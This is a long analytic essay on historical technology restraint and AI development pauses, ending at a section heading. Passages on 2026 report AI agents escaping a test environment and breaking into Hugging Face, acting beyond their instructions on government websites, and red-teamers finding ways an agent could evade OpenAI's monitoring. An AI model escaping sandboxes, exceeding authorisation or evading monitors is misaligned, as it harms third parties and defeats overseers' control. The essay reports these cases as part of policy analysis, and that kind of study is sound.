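Embryo editing has followed a similar course. In August 2025, the investor Lucas Harrington was still evaluating whether to help build an embryo-editing company (NPR, 2025). He now runs one, Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company has looked for places to work abroad where the rules may be looser, including the United Arab Emirates. Harrington denies a report that Preventive had found a couple ready to take part. According to KQED, he says the company won't bring a baby to term until research shows the technique is safe.

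Cathy Tie, another entrepreneur, launched the Manhattan Project in August 2025 and soon renamed the company Manhattan Genomics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A* describes the company's goal as turning embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business. Within months Tie had closed it and started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was still testing its method on cells in September 2026.

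So the bans still have an effect, since both companies say they must prove safety first and one is looking overseas. Established companies also have reason to support the bans, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole gene therapy field. Three scientific and industry bodies have called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. But Harrington has suggested that editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes him calling it potentially one of the century's most important health technologies. If he is right about the price and someone shows that the method is safe, legislators will face much more pressure than they did in 2018.

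### Whether history undercounts restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has happened. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop far better than the ones that nobody built. Some abandoned projects left no public record. When a record survives, historians may conclude that the technology could never have worked, even if the people in charge dropped it because they thought it was too dangerous.

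His survey includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It also includes weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on. For centuries, nobody in England built mechanised sawmills because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas is surely right that cases of restraint are easy to miss, but many of his examples aren't restraint in the sense relevant here. The nuclear-powered aircraft was cancelled partly because of its cost, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish and that some projects ended because of infighting or because officials thought they wouldn't work. A list of restraint cases should exclude those projects and include the forgotten cases,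 and nobody knows which group is larger.

People also forget failed attempts to stop a technology. In the 1970s many scientists and religious leaders opposed in vitro fertilisation, and the US government withheld research money from it. British doctors delivered the first baby conceived this way in 1978, private clinics spread the technique, and today few people remember that anyone tried to prevent it.

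To calculate a success rate, someone would have to list the technologies that people were trying to stop at a given date, before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow all of them. The closest thing in Maas's survey is his count of nuclear weapons programmes. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 and abandoned most of them, which is impressive for a technology with such obvious military value. But many of those states could rely on a powerful ally's protection instead of their own weapons, and the great powers pressed them to stop. Applying the same rate to companies competing for customers would be risky.

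Past cases are more helpful for judging how long restraint can last. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger observes that most of the global pauses he knows of have lasted around 50 years. He considers this useful evidence about whether a pause could last a century, but much less useful for a pause of a thousand years.

Heninger also uses nuclear power to argue that holding a technology back doesn't require a global police state. American rules applied only in America, but they seem to have slowed reactor research everywhere. For example, an experimental molten-salt reactor in China follows a design that Americans tested in the 1960s. Heninger thinks research slowed because innovation depends on a few places with the right skills, money and laws, so when regulation crushes it in one of them, the work often doesn't move elsewhere. Copying is much easier than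 inventing, though, and India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons long after others had shown how. For AI, this difference makes slowing the next frontier model more realistic, provided no rival abroad is close behind.

### Features that recur, and whether AI has them

In most of the successful cases, the companies or countries that could have deployed the technology had only a modest amount to gain. Geoengineering would have benefited the whole world, and much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no power company can sell. Korzekwa considers these modest gains the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI is different because its developers can charge customers directly. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps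 break even a few years later, whereas a reactor takes much longer to pay for itself.

Heninger replies in the essay that politicians don't know AI will be so profitable, only that its promoters say so. That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. When Korzekwa wrote, AI received around $100 billion a year in funding, much less than the hundreds of billions or trillions he thought were at stake in the other cases. Krueger now describes AI as a multi-trillion-dollar investment.

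Maas also notes that people often abandoned technologies that would have needed many years of spending before they produced anything useful. AI is different because a company developing it can sell each model along the way and use the money to train the next.

Several of these technologies were much easier to stop because substitutes existed. Italy could burn gas, refrigerator makers could use other chemicals, and vaccine researchers could run ordinary trials. During a short delay in AI, customers could keep using the current model. But there is no substitute for what superintelligence is supposed to offer, such as rapid cures for many diseases, so a long halt would mean giving up much more than a delay of a year or two.

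Frontier AI resembles nuclear power and CFCs in having few suppliers and equipment that is hard to hide. But Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The resemblance to nuclear power and CFCs also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights.

Professional norms worked best early, while a field was small. A few prestigious scientists could maintain the taboo on geoengineering, and one of them could break it. Many people have already built careers on AI, so a taboo on the whole subject is no longer realistic. A norm against particular acts, such as releasing a model that has failed its safety tests, might still be realistic. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people viewed building AI in violation of regulations the way they view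 running an unlicensed nuclear reactor. The AI company employees who asked for a way to slow down might support such a norm.

Norms against deploying risky technology need an authority to enforce them. Ethics boards and nuclear regulators could block projects because they didn't share in the profits and took the blame for disasters. The company that will sell an AI model still usually decides whether to release it. Congress could create an AI regulator with the same incentives as those bodies, but the regulator might block too much, as critics think nuclear regulators did with power plants and ethics boards did with challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers.

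Shocking events often led to the creation of such authorities or made them stricter. People still cite Tuskegee and Fukushima. Several serious AI incidents in 2026 helped change Amodei's mind, but none has had an effect on the public comparable to Chernobyl's. Waiting for such an event is a poor plan, because the public's response is hard to predict and the event itself might be catastrophic.

Partial success may also be worth less for AI than for other technologies. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a country that blocks half its planned reactors avoids roughly half the waste. The bans on embryo editing failed once, and three children were born with edited genes. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa thinks possible, restraint that failed even once would not be enough.

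## Whether one company's restraint survives competition

In most of the historical cases, a government or a whole profession held the technology back. A company that considers holding back alone faces a different objection, that rivals will build the technology anyway. Many who raise this objection also expect those rivals to neglect safety to get ahead.

### A model of the race

The best-known account of how competition could make everyone less careful comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow a team down. The model uses these quantities:

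- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum called *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill decides the race, and when it is low, a team can win by taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

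The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is.

1. Both start with the same level of safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning.
2. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This would raise its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*.
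3. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the team values its own success *e* more than its rival's. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
4. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. That costs it *ε*/2.
5. Both teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If that comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

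With *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, each team ends up at a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Neither has gained anything, since each still wins half the time.

With *n* teams, the formula becomes *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.3. Each team wins less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The result changes if every team can see the others' capabilities. Suppose the best team leads the next by *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake it only by giving up more than *Δ* in safety, and finds this worthwhile unless the leader's safety is as low as *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3. The most capable team always wins, but competition makes it less safe. A larger lead would let it be more careful, which is the reasoning behind building up a lead and later giving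 some of it up to improve safety.

These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when *μ* is 1.5.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

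In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more hostility both make a disaster more likely, with one exception. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

They were more surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous, which is awkward for anyone who wants outsiders to report on AI companies. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival that reads this estimate learns something about Anthropic's capability, and in their model of the race, that knowledge can increase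 the danger.

But the model leaves out the main reason to let evaluators in, which is to check whether companies have kept their promises about safety. Its teams can't make such promises or check each other's. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could take teams away from the race's usual outcome, and agreements need this kind of checking. They also assume a single prize for the first team to finish. Real AI companies sell each model as they go, so coming second still pays well, and a company with a bad safety record can lose staff and customers. Both weaken the pressure to cut corners on safety. The pressure would be closest to the model's if companies came to believe that whoever first built superintelligence would win everything.

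### How long a pause can delay the frontier

How much rivals could replace is easier to estimate. If they keep working at the same speed, then

delay to the frontier = the length of the pause or the gap to the nearest developer that doesn't join, whichever is shorter

A company four months ahead of everyone else could stop for a year and delay the frontier by only four months. After that, a company that hadn't stopped would have the most capable model in the world.

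*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's rough estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 put Anthropic's own lead at less than a month.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

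| Who stops | Nearest developer that continues | Longest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Another leading US company | Less than a month (CA23) to a few months (Amodei) |
| All leading US companies | Moonshot | About 3 months |
| Those companies and every Chinese developer | Amazon | About 6 months |

On these figures, Anthropic's six-week delay could hold up the frontier for the full six weeks if its lead is a few months, but for less than four weeks if CA23 is right. The last row is optimistic, because a developer can't take back weights it has already published. Even if Moonshot stopped, anyone with enough chips could continue training Kimi.

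The gaps also depend on when and how they are measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days over the next 29 because no better open-weight model came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do.

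An American pause might therefore gain three to ten months. It could gain somewhat more if the leading companies have much stronger unreleased models, since Raschka could compare only public ones.

All of this assumes that rivals keep working at the same speed, and there are reasons to expect that they won't. Suppose a leader stops indefinitely and a rival is three months behind. To reach the level of capability that the leader would have reached in another three months, the rival needs to make six months of progress at its usual speed, so it arrives three months later than the leader would have. At half speed, it takes twelve months and arrives nine months late. If it works a quarter faster, it takes 4.8 months and arrives less than two months late.

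If the leading company pauses, a follower that has been copying it may slow down too. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Chinese companies had already begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. Once the follower is in front, it also has to find out for itself what works. But it may speed up if the paused company's customers, investors and researchers move to it. A pause of a few weeks probably causes little of this movement, but one lasting years could cause a great deal.

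### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to stop some of its work in 2026. In July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.) Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

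OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only cost it quantified was monitoring its models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running those models.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made this a clear test of competitive pressure, and OpenAI paused anyway. OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone.

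The pause didn't leave OpenAI short of customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had released GPT-6 Astra and was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

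OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from late September to 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had also found that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI resumed after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

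During that pause, OpenAI also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but was also too likely to do things nobody had authorised. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company gives up more by shelving a model it has already paid to train than by postponing a plan.

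Rivals don't seem to have gained much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that it roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model. On the index Raschka used, Anthropic was ahead in early December. But in mid-September, before OpenAI's second pause, Karpf had already described Anthropic as winning the race, so the pause may not have contributed to that lead.

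Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks in the autumn and said no incident had prompted the decision. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety hadn't progressed enough by January. If METR is right that Anthropic is working twice as fast as a year ago, the company now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks last year.

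The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. The stock had been on the market for only eleven days, and one day's trading is little evidence of why people bought it, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that any delay must frighten shareholders.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be reckless, because an employee would probably expose it. That seems right about an outright lie, but it is less reassuring about a delay that is partly real and partly convenient, since no employee would have anything definite to expose.

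By the end of the year, both leading companies had slowed down by roughly similar amounts, so neither fell far behind. Each slowed for its own reasons, without a binding agreement. Nobody has yet seen what happens when one leader stops for six months and the others carry on.

Moonshot's restraint is more surprising, because people usually cite Chinese open-weight developers as the reason nobody else can hold back. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, so Moonshot gave up little of commercial value. The removal also did little to keep hacking skills from users, because the model still scored far above the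 previous version's 33%, and people who download the weights can train the missing skills back in.

Companies also give outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that the four groups publish independently, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

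This kind of access has already revealed weaknesses in one company's monitoring. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. The researchers also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

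### Promises without penalties

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it called for the whole industry to take steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But the accord was voluntary, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement.

The chemical industry has tried something similar for much longer. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices that every member had to adopt. In the programme's early years, the association required no outside audits and expelled nobody for ignoring the practices.

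In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report the dangerous chemicals they release, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They compared each facility's releases with what would be expected for its size and industry, and looked at whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies.

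Members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme, and dirtier companies had been more likely to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. They used data up to 2001 and a method meant to correct for which companies chose to join. One plausible explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to other members.

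AI has far fewer leading companies than the chemical industry, so each one can watch the others more closely, and embedded evaluators are a check that Responsible Care lacked. But King and Lenox could identify the free riders only because a law required factories to report their emissions. AI companies have no comparable public record of their safety efforts, so a researcher today would struggle to prove that one of them had quietly done less than it promised in September.

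Karpf thinks the problem goes deeper than weak promises. He grants that Amodei sincerely believes in the dangers, but notes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to postpone selling shares. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf concludes that the industry should not design its own rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

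Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He expects the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

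The reports published so far don't fit the comparison with Arthur Andersen very well. METR told the public that OpenAI had left an important kind of training unmonitored, whereas Arthur Andersen kept approving Enron's accounts. Still, the arrangement is only months old. The problem with pay that Karpf worries about would take years to appear, and the companies could end the access if a report hurt them badly enough.

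Amodei replies to critics in general that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. He does not now rely on companies to police themselves, and his November essay asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Karpf wrote two months before that essay, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should write the law.

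Another objection to Amodei's strategy doesn't depend on his motives. Anthropic's example encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but its success also encourages them to build more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the added competition. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he thinks it works less well. If Anthropic fell a month or two behind, it would probably keep most of its influence over recruits and rivals' safety practices while putting less pressure on other companies to hurry. But it would have less of a lead to give up for safety later.

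### When competitors agree to slow down

In the race model, each company would take more care if it knew that the others would too. The obvious remedy is for the companies to promise one another that they will, but American competition law makes that difficult.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own product for any reason. But if it delays because a rival has promised to do the same, the two start to look like a cartel, since customers get less than competition would have given them. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable.

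On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. They alleged the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

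The subscribers have a hard case to make because courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and several chief executives could have praised the same essay independently. Anthropic's statement in August that it saw no need to pause, just as OpenAI was pausing, also suggests that they weren't conspiring. The case would be stronger if the companies had agreed not to train new models before a set date, which is roughly what a joint pause would require.

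A company that stops alone takes the least antitrust risk, but it stands to lose the most business to competitors. The legal risk is greatest when companies promise each other to stop, and they can reduce it by agreeing on less. For example, they could share safety test results or describe how a model escaped its sandbox, while each decides for itself when to release its models. They can also jointly ask Congress for a rule, because American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together.

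Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but an exemption might also shelter companies that wanted to keep prices high or new competitors out. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies in advance which agreements the government wouldn't challenge, but that wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

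## What employees, consumers, protesters and local voters can change

A company that fears losing business to its rivals may still hold back a risky technology if it would lose more by deploying it. People without public office can't order it to stop, but they can increase those losses. Employees can withhold their work, customers their money and towns their land, while protesters can damage the reputation that helps a company get all three. How much these losses affect a company's decision depends largely on how easily it can replace what it loses.

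### Protests and share prices

Most protests do little direct harm to a company. They are more likely to influence it through investors, who read about the protest and start to worry about the company's customers or staff. In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a test of whether investors react this way. They examined 342 protests between 1962 and 1990 against companies listed on American stock markets, all reported in the New York Times. Of these, 38 concerned nuclear threats and safety.

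A share price can fall during a protest simply because the whole market is falling. To allow for this, King and Soule calculated the abnormal return, which is the difference between what a share did and what its past behaviour would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the return the share usually earns when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly it usually follows the market. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% and the share by only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%.

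King and Soule added up the abnormal returns on the target company's shares over 26 trading days, starting 20 days before each protest because news of it often gets out early. On average the shares lost 1.03% more than expected. The loss was only 0.4% after they removed protests that coincided with other important news about the company, such as layoffs or a lawsuit.

For a company worth $50 billion, a drop of 0.4 to 1 percent means a loss of $200 million to $500 million. But share price changes at individual companies typically varied by almost nine percentage points, so few executives could tell from their own share price whether a protest had done any harm.

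Each extra paragraph about a protest in the New York Times was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points, while the number of protesters and the number of organisations behind them made no measurable difference. Protests about labour and consumer issues did the most damage, probably because companies depend on workers and customers. Companies the newspaper had already covered heavily suffered less, since investors learned little that was new.

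These results are discouraging for people who protest against a risky technology. They usually object to harm to the public, not to the company's own workers or customers, and environmental protests caused no measurable extra fall in share prices. The leading AI companies are also in the news every day. However, King and Soule measured share prices, not decisions, so a protest could have changed a company's plans without affecting its share price, or the reverse.

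### Which boycotts win concessions

King found that the typical boycott hardly reduces sales, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*. One reason is that people don't follow through. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King describes purchasing records showing that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who didn't support it.

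Boycotts work fairly often. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. He concluded that boycotts influence companies mostly by damaging their reputations.

His later study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), examined boycotts from 1990 to 2005. The following figures come from Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The study covered 133 boycotts against 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won some concession. A target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Highly admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies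 that *Fortune* magazine didn't rank, so they have a reason to settle early.

A boycott meant to stop a technology is likely to have less than a one-in-four chance of success. Every boycott in the data had appeared in at least one of five national newspapers, and most boycotts probably never do. Many of the demands were also easy to meet. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Abandoning its next model would be a larger concession for an AI company, because it would be giving up its main product.

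Large buyers can pressure companies in ways that scattered consumers can't. Stanford University's *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021) reports that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales in 2009 during a boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Students had persuaded dozens of universities to end their licensing deals with one of its brands. The company agreed to open a new factory and rehire the workers.

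Large buyers have also stopped a technology. In the 1990s Monsanto sold American farmers NewLeaf, a potato it had genetically engineered to resist beetles. Regulators had approved it, and few diners had refused to eat it. But McDonald's and other food companies worried that their customers would object, and they could easily buy other potatoes. Around 2000 they told their suppliers they didn't want NewLeaf, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001.

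Losing a few thousand subscribers would hardly affect AI companies. OpenAI was already turning away new subscribers in September 2026, so a boycott would mostly have made room for other customers. Businesses and governments that sign large contracts have more influence, and they could demand particular safety tests before buying. Such demands would steer AI development rather than stop it, because these customers still want to buy a model.

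Boycotts can also weaken a company politically. Targeted companies give significantly less to election campaigns afterwards, and politicians return a larger share of those companies' donations. This could matter to boycotters whose real aim is a new law.

### How a movement divided the German drug companies

German drug companies were among the first to explore genetic engineering, and in the early 1980s Germany applied for more biotechnology patents per person than the United States. By the early 1990s, some of its largest companies had fallen behind, and Hoechst's $37 million insulin plant in Frankfurt stood idle. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) investigated how far a protest movement was responsible. They studied six companies between 1980 and 1990, using newspaper articles, company documents and 18 interviews with executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

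The German movement against genetic engineering lacked most of the usual means of forcing a company to change. No consumer boycott succeeded, and Germans readily used genetically engineered drugs from abroad. Workers' representatives saw the activists as a threat to jobs. Parliament passed no law on the subject until 1990, and that law permitted most of what the movement opposed. Executives rejected the movement's arguments in private as well as in public.

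Activists gave residents ready-made objection forms, and a company had to answer each objection before it could get a permit. They bought a few shares so that they could challenge managers at annual meetings. They could draw on distrust of the industry after thalidomide, a German sedative that caused birth defects. They also had allies in politics and the courts. In Hesse, the Green politician Joschka Fischer became environment minister in 1985, and his ministry blocked Hoechst's permits until a new government restored them. Some lower courts ruled that companies couldn't open such plants until parliament had passed a law on them.

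Weber and colleagues trace the effect on company decisions through several steps:

1. Public hostility made biotechnology embarrassing for the executives and scientists who supported it. A former head of research recalled colleagues who wouldn't tell their children what they worked on.
2. Those supporters then pushed less hard for it, and uncommitted executives had a reason to keep their distance.
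3. Rivals inside the company gained an argument. Managers of chemical divisions wanted the money for themselves, and some chemists feared that biologists would replace them. Both groups could now cite public concern.
4. Permits became unpredictable. Boehringer Mannheim got one in a few months, while Hoechst waited four years or more.
5. Delay made the investment look worse in the company's own calculations. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late reduced its total return by 30%, compared with 10% for going half over the development budget.

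Most of the company insiders who helped the movement therefore did not sympathise with it. They had their own reasons to oppose biotechnology, and companies with several lines of business had more such insiders.

| Company | Local protest | Business | What it did | New biotech drugs in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Strong | Chemicals and drugs | Decided in 1988 to invest abroad | Few |
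| Bayer | Strong | Chemicals and drugs | Set up production in California | Few |
| BASF | Moderate | Mostly chemicals | Put its main research centre near Boston | Few |
| Schering | Strong | Chemicals and drugs, then mainly drugs | Held back, then bought two American firms | More |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Weak | Drugs | Expanded in Bavaria | More |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Weak | Drugs | Kept its existing sites | More |

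The pattern fits the explanation, but six companies are too few to prove it. The two companies that faced the weakest protests were also the most specialised, so it is hard to tell whether weak protests or specialisation protected them. Schering is the most informative case because it faced strong protests in Berlin and did better once it decided to concentrate on drugs, but it did so partly by buying companies in the United States. Executives whose projects failed may also have preferred to blame activists when interviewed years later.

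On the most favourable reading, the movement delayed several German plants and drove others abroad. It did less to keep the technology from the public, since German patients could use the imported drugs. Moving abroad still disadvantaged the companies, because it separated researchers from the people who knew how to make and sell a drug.

AI companies with other profitable businesses, such as Google and Amazon, might also have executives who would rather spend the AI money elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have few other businesses to invest in. If the German pattern holds, outside critics should find fewer allies among executives at these two companies, though they may find more among the researchers.

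### What Google's staff achieved

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone video under Project Maven. Employees who found out objected that the company should have no part in war. Their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, eventually gathered about 4,000 signatures, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

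The employees had clearly changed what Google did. The company had wanted the contract, which was worth at least $9 million and, according to internal emails, could grow to $250 million a year. But even the larger figure was a tiny part of Google's revenue, and the company was competing hard for the engineers who were complaining. A reputation that drove them away would have hurt Google more than ending the contract.

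The Google employees' success didn't stop the military from using the technology. Google's engineers were hard to replace, but the military could turn to other suppliers. Other contractors continued Project Maven, and in 2024 the software company Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version.

The result at Google didn't last either. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. By then technology companies had cut many jobs, and Google was much less worried about losing staff who protested. Employees who win a promise may therefore need to keep enough bargaining power to defend it.

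### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

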